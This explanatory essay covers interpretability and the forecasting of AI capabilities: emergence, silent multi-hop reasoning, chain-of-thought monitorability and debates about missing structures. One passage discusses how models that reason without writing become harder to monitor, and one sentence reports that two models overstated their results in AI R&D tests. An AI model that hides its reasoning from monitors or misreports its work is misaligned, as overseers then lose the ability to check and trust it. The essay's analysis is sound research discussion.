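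*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* includes a partial test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. The researchers used the names of about 580 image categories to work out how to rotate directions from a language model into a classifier, then tested the rotation on 120 other categories. In all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, the transferred direction raised the score of the right category on average, and transfers from classifiers to language models also worked. But the transferred directions had about a fifth as strong an effect as the receiving model's own directions, and two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related categories.

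People had also chosen the classifiers' categories. Vision models that had learned from images without labels did not match the language models' J-spaces at all, as one would expect if the human categories produced the match. The mismatch could also come from a limit of the method, since the J-lens works backwards from a model's outputs and these models have no built-in output that names things. The experiment compared only how models arrange concepts, so it did not test whether the classifiers share intermediate results through a workspace.

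A stronger test needs systems that solve problems in several steps without having learned from human text. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. Its network outputs both a choice of move and an estimate of who will win. Researchers could look for an internal representation of a fact that matters to both, such as a knight being pinned in front of its king, and replace it with the representation of a free knight. If the move and the estimate both changed as predicted, the network would be using one representation for two purposes, as Claude did when a single swap changed its answers about France. Researchers would have to adapt the lens to find directions that affect moves instead of words.

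The table compares systems that could separate the possible causes.

| System | Shared cause it removes | What could still explain a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on text that a simple program generated | Human text | The transformer design |
| Agent that learns many different games by trial and error | Human text and human examples | Engineers' choice of network and games |
| Video model trained without captions or labels | Human text and categories | People's choice of what to film |
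| Language model with a design unlike the transformer | The transformer design | Human text |

A positive result from a system with no shared causes would be stronger evidence than positive results from many more language models. In the earlier illustration, ten models with correlated results counted as about 1.2 independent ones. Adding one independent system would raise that total by 1, to about 2.2, while adding ten more language models would raise it by only about 0.02.

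A negative result would be harder to interpret. A program that plays only chess may have too few specialised parts to need a common channel, and Huh and colleagues do not expect systems built for a single purpose to converge. The agent that plays many games would be a fairer test, especially if it had to use something it worked out in one part of a game for several later decisions. The transformer trained on generated text would be the easiest to build. The program generating the text could answer two-step questions by looking up each answer in a table, so no writer with a workspace would have contributed to the text. If the model learned to answer new two-step questions and developed a J-space, human text could not be the reason.

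## Predicting capabilities from internal structure, and how such predictions have fared

If researchers established that independently trained systems form a J-space, they would want to use this to predict what future models can do. They could infer that an ability will follow because a structure has formed, or that the ability cannot develop because the structure is missing.

Predicting that a system will develop a capability because it has a particular internal structure requires evidence that the structure usually leads to that capability. The prediction can be reasonable even if some systems develop the capability without the structure. But ruling out the capability because the structure is missing requires evidence that no system can develop it without that structure.

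Researchers can therefore predict an ability from the presence of a structure that the ability doesn't require, provided that similar systems use the structure for that ability, that it reliably forms before the ability appears, and that it seldom forms in systems that never gain the ability. To predict from a structure's absence that a system will lack an ability, they need a structure that the ability requires under certain constraints, a future system subject to the same constraints, and a measuring method that would not miss the structure, as the first linear probes missed the board representation in Othello-GPT.

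### How sudden new abilities are

Looking inside a model is most useful if its capabilities can't be predicted from its scores. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which language models performed at chance until they reached a certain size and then did much better, and called such abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among them. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that the improvements looked sudden because of how researchers scored the tasks.

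Scoring can create a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Anyone who tracked the probability of each token would have seen the improvement before the score rose.

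This explains only some cases, so forecasters cannot always rely on smooth measures such as the loss. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, several teams have since found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

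*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why averages mislead. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that differed in their random starting values. The task required repeating an earlier pattern, and the copies that learned it improved abruptly, at different points in training. Every copy of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller copies never did. If two of ten copies succeed at one size and seven of ten at the next, the average rises from 20% to 70%, even though each copy either learns the task or doesn't. A developer who trains one large model can therefore use a smooth average trend to estimate how likely the model is to learn a task, but not to determine whether it will.

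The jumps coincided with changes in attention. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before a model could do a task and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those of the same heads in the next checkpoint. This immediately produced most of the missing performance. They conclude that learning where to attend was the bottleneck, and the other mechanisms the task required do seem to have been in place. But in a copying task, supplying the right attention pattern comes close to supplying the answer, so the result may not extend to harder abilities.

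This bottleneck is also not universal. On one artificial task, a network that mixes information between positions without attention was about ten times better than a transformer at learning the right pattern. A forecast based on attention patterns could therefore fail when engineers change the architecture. More generally, the 2025 paper *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that no theory yet predicts which tasks need only a larger network and which need a qualitative change in its internal structure.

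### A forecast from a precursor

A useful forecast has to give a date in advance and count its false alarms. Howe (2026) did this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* for the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The induction circuit has two attention heads, and the one that records the previous token (the previous-token head) forms first, so Howe used it as an alarm.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random starting values, and they gained the ability between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table compares ways of forecasting when each model would gain it.

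| Basis of the forecast | Agreement with the true order of the 30 models (1 is perfect) | Typical notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | None, since all 30 get the same date | Available before training |
| Training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |

The loss ranked the models as well as the internal measure did, but it gave a signal only once the ability had begun to appear. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues derived from training settings makes predictions well in advance but cannot distinguish between the models. Guessing the middle of the range for every model would have been wrong by up to 875 steps, or about 13%. Howe's rule predicted a 300-step window for each model, and the ability appeared within that window in all 15 models that had not been used to set the rule. Howe then applied the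 rule unchanged to new models, and it was right for all 10 with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

Howe also trained models that could never gain the ability, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. But in a language where knowing the previous token helped with prediction for another reason, the head formed in all ten models that could not learn to continue sequences, and all ten set off the alarm. The head was probably useful to those models for something other than continuing sequences.

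The false alarms disappeared when predictions were made only after the head had formed and the model had shown the first signs of copying. Neither signal was enough alone. In the original 30 models, early copying did not predict when the full ability would arrive.

The gap of 975 steps also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, made the gap 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule worked better than a fixed gap. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies that the ability will appear at around step 5,950. This rule was right for all five models trained with a learning rate that Howe had not tried before.

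These predictions depended on knowing the mechanism. In separate experiments, Howe tried a measure that did not require this knowledge. It first seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it gave false alarms on new runs and had mostly been detecting the experimenters' own changes to training. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows of a precursor. To forecast two-step reasoning from a J-space, researchers would need many training runs of models large enough to learn such reasoning, including some models that form a J-space but never learn to reason this way.

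Forecasting from behaviour does not require knowing a model's internal mechanisms, but it can miss the effects of a change in how developers train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used models' answers on old, nearly solved tests to predict their abilities six months ahead. Judges compared the answers in pairs and found useful signals in them, but underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which had improved sharply over the reference models. An internal measure calibrated on those older models might have failed in the same way.

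### Questions that a model must answer without writing

Silent multi-hop reasoning is a good test of predictions that a model can't do something because it lacks some internal structure, since there are definite reasons to expect a limit on this kind of reasoning. For example, a model might be asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and the model has to give it immediately, without writing "86" first.

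Depth may limit how many facts a model can recall in sequence. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes a mechanism in which earlier layers find the intermediate fact and later layers use it for the next step. For example, a 60-layer model that needed 10 layers to process the question and 15 to recall each fact could make at most three hops. The proofs about depth do not imply a limit this low, so it would have to come from the number of layers trained models use for each recall.

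A limited workspace would affect different tasks than limited depth would. A chain of four hops requires holding only one intermediate result at a time, since each result replaces the last, but a sum of four unrelated facts may require holding several at once. If depth is the main limit, chains should be much harder than sums. If workspace capacity is the main limit, accuracy on sums should fall as the number of facts grows.

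Early results suggested that silent reasoning was very weak. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts, which they could not have seen combined in their training text. The models could not silently combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. In *Physics of Language Models*, even the models that failed the two-step questions recalled at least 99% of birth years when asked directly, so they did not fail for lack of knowledge.

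*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, posted in January 2026, tested newer models on facts they had learned in ordinary training. The questions had many possible answers, so guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

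No model did much better than chance on four hops. This looks more like a limit than an accumulation of small errors. If each hop had the same independent chance of success, 60% on two hops would imply about 77% per hop, or 46% on three hops and 36% on four. Gemini 3 Pro scored below 46% on three hops and far below 36% on four. Its scores call for some caution because its developer provides no way to switch off its reasoning, so the test had to use a workaround.

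Two further experiments complicate the explanation based on depth. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without these filler tokens, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. Filler gives a transformer more positions to compute in, but information still passes through the same number of layers before the answer. The gain must therefore come from the extra positions, each of which has its own residual stream for holding intermediate results.

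In the other experiment, the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three hops perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. It had done worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts itself. The model has enough layers for four quick look-ups in a table, so recalling facts from its weights must either take up too many layers or sometimes fail.

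Models were better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same length, as a limit on depth would predict. The difference was smaller than the tester had expected, so a limit on how much a model can hold at once is also possible. But adding a long list of numbers also takes several steps. Nobody examined the models' internal activity during these questions.

The results do settle one forecast from January 2023, when the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Gao's test was whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to Leonhard Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro correctly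 answered lead (number 82) in about 80% of attempts with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did. A forecaster who had looked only at GPT-4 would have had good reason to agree with Gao.

### How writing and looping lift the limit

A chain of thought lifts the limit because the model runs through its layers again for every token it writes. To answer the Tesla question, a model can write "86" in one pass and look up element 86 in the next. It can make more hops by writing more text, so it doesn't need enough layers to make every hop in one pass or an internal place to keep each result.

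Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer cannot carry out sufficiently long serial reasoning without writing text, because it lacks the memory to do so internally. The text serves as working memory, so they concluded that people can monitor this reasoning by reading the text.

The argument is sound for a fixed architecture, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently long". In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could silently solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved silently would take such a student about six minutes. These times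 measure how hard the problems are for people, so they don't show how many steps the model took.

Part of this progress comes from better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as their base models get better at predicting text. A standard measure of pretraining can therefore partly predict this ability without anyone looking inside the network.

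The architecture can change too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A 40-layer network that loops three times applies 120 rounds of processing to each token. *Opening the Black Box* describes other designs that add capacity in a similar way, by passing vectors instead of words from one step of reasoning to the next. Researchers know little about the mechanisms that form inside such models.

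If the report about Astra is right, a forecast that relied on fixed depth would have failed even though the proofs behind it are correct, because the engineers would have removed the fixed depth that the proofs assume.

No one has run a comparable test on the workspace. If the J-space is a bottleneck in ordinary use, and not only when researchers ablate it, models that reason better without writing out their steps should hold more in it, keep its contents for longer, or spread them over more positions. Researchers could check this by applying the J-lens to a series of models that are increasingly good at such reasoning.

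### Three arguments that something is missing

The best-known predictions based on a missing structure concern much broader abilities. Several prominent researchers have argued that language models lack some structure that advanced intelligence needs, and that making the models larger will not add it.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It centres on a world model that predicts the consequences of possible actions in an abstract form, leaving out unpredictable detail. The system plans by trying out sequences of actions in this model and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. LeCun objects that a language model which produces one token after another does no such planning, and that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. He has also argued that errors accumulate.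 If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that minds need explicit machinery for symbols. A child who learns what "twice" means can double any number, because the rule contains a variable that any number can fill. A network trained on examples may learn something that works only for numbers like those it has seen. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic systems.

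François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of reasoning, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it has. A system trained on enormous amounts of data can look skilled at the tasks it has practised and still fail at new ones. As a remedy, Chollet proposes program search, in which the system builds small candidate programs to explain a new problem and a neural network suggests which to try first.

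These arguments deserve to be taken seriously because they all identify real weaknesses. Language models of the time lost track of long tasks, failed on unfamiliar versions of familiar problems, and did badly on puzzles that most people found easy. The question is whether these weaknesses came from a missing structure that training could not produce.

### The record since 2025

Chollet's own tests provide the clearest record. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People could solve all its games when it launched.

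| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) and 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | No early result | 99% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) and 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

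The early figures come from the papers that introduced the two tests, and the later ones from ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Anyone who concluded in May 2025 that language models lacked the structure needed for ARC-AGI-2 would have been proved wrong within 18 months.

AI systems improved just as fast in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had guided the approach, and Claude had gone well beyond him by the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

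LeCun's formula shows how much such a proof depends on catching errors. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected mistake, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be about 4 in 100 million. The formula's math is correct, but it wrongly assumes that a system never recovers from an error. A model can detect a mistake in its own writing and go back to fix it, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow.

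Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product now builds symbolic world models. He relies on an ARC Prize report on how Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games. In one game, Astra recorded the current level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of the mechanisms in its own compact notation, and worked out what each control did. Marcus adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this skill is or how the system works.

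His claim that solving new problems involves manipulating symbols has held up well. It is less clear that he was right that engineers have to build the symbolic machinery into the system, because a trained model may have learned to write such notation by itself. Too little is known about Astra's design to be certain. The notation is also only Astra's output, so it does not show that the network contains a symbolic structure, and no one has published a swap or ablation that would.

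Chollet can make a similar argument. He suggested in late 2024 that o3 was already doing a kind of program search, with written chains of thought as its programs. If so, program search alone was not enough for ARC-AGI-2, since o3 scored 3% on it. Later models may have searched better, but that would be an improvement in degree rather than the addition of a missing component.

### Whether the missing part came from outside the network

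Defenders of all three arguments can reasonably reply that the structure in question is necessary, that a network alone still lacks it, and that today's systems succeed because engineers added it outside the network. Written reasoning provides a memory for symbols. Running many attempts and keeping the best amounts to a search. Lean checks proofs using fixed rules that were not learned from data.

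The history partly supports this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results in mid-2023 first gave the company confidence that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. This involved a change in how developers trained and ran models, as well as an increase in size. On ARC-AGI-3, too, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with one setup and 100% with another, a difference of nearly 30 percentage points due to what surrounded the network.

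But a chain of thought is the network's own output, so the reply still depends on what the network can do. Writing adds memory, but the network has to select what to write, read it correctly and use it for the next step. If the network could not represent rules and possible actions in some form, extra memory would not have helped much. Astra also did mathematics without writing out any reasoning, which the reply does not easily explain. The reply is most convincing for Lean, because the checker does something that the network does not.

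To make the reply testable, its defenders would have to specify in advance what counts as the missing part. Otherwise they can credit any success to whatever tool happened to be available, and any failure to its absence. Suppose they claim that nothing can master ARC-AGI-3 without an explicit symbolic record of the game. Researchers could take one model and have it play in several conditions:

- with everything it normally uses
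- without the ability to run code
- with its notes deleted after every move
- with filler tokens in place of any writing, so that it keeps some of the extra computation but loses the record

If the claim is right, scores will collapse when the record is removed, and filler will not restore them. If the model still played well, the claim's defenders could suggest that it keeps the record internally. Researchers could test that by replacing the network's representation of the hub's orientation with a different one and checking whether the next move changes to match. The claim would be refuted if the model kept playing well with no written record and researchers found no internal one through careful swaps.

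Claims about planning need a different comparison. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of tests for robots, found none designed to measure whether predicting the future helps a robot act. It proposes comparing a system that plans with a world model against a matched system that goes straight from camera images and instructions to actions. Researchers would give both the same tasks under the same conditions and report the difference for each ability separately. The world model might help a lot with stacking unstable objects, for example, and not at all with opening a drawer. A large and lasting advantage for the world model would support LeCun. But the direct system might also have learned an internal world model, as the Othello networks learned to represent the board, so researchers would have to look inside both systems.

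### Where systems still fall short

The AI systems of late 2026 still fail at much of the work that people do for a living. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

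Research may be harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human method they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they had already been exposed to it, so their attempts were not a fair test of invention.

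Someone who thinks the models lack a necessary structure could cite these failures, and LeCun's account fits the second one fairly well. Inventing a training method requires predicting which expensive experiments are worth running, which means planning with a model of how training works. But the models may also have had too little training on long research projects, where feedback is slow and success is hard to score. If that is the problem, further training on such projects should raise the scores of networks with the same design. If a planner is missing, scores should level off despite further training, and adding an explicit planner should raise them more than using the same amount of computation in any other way.
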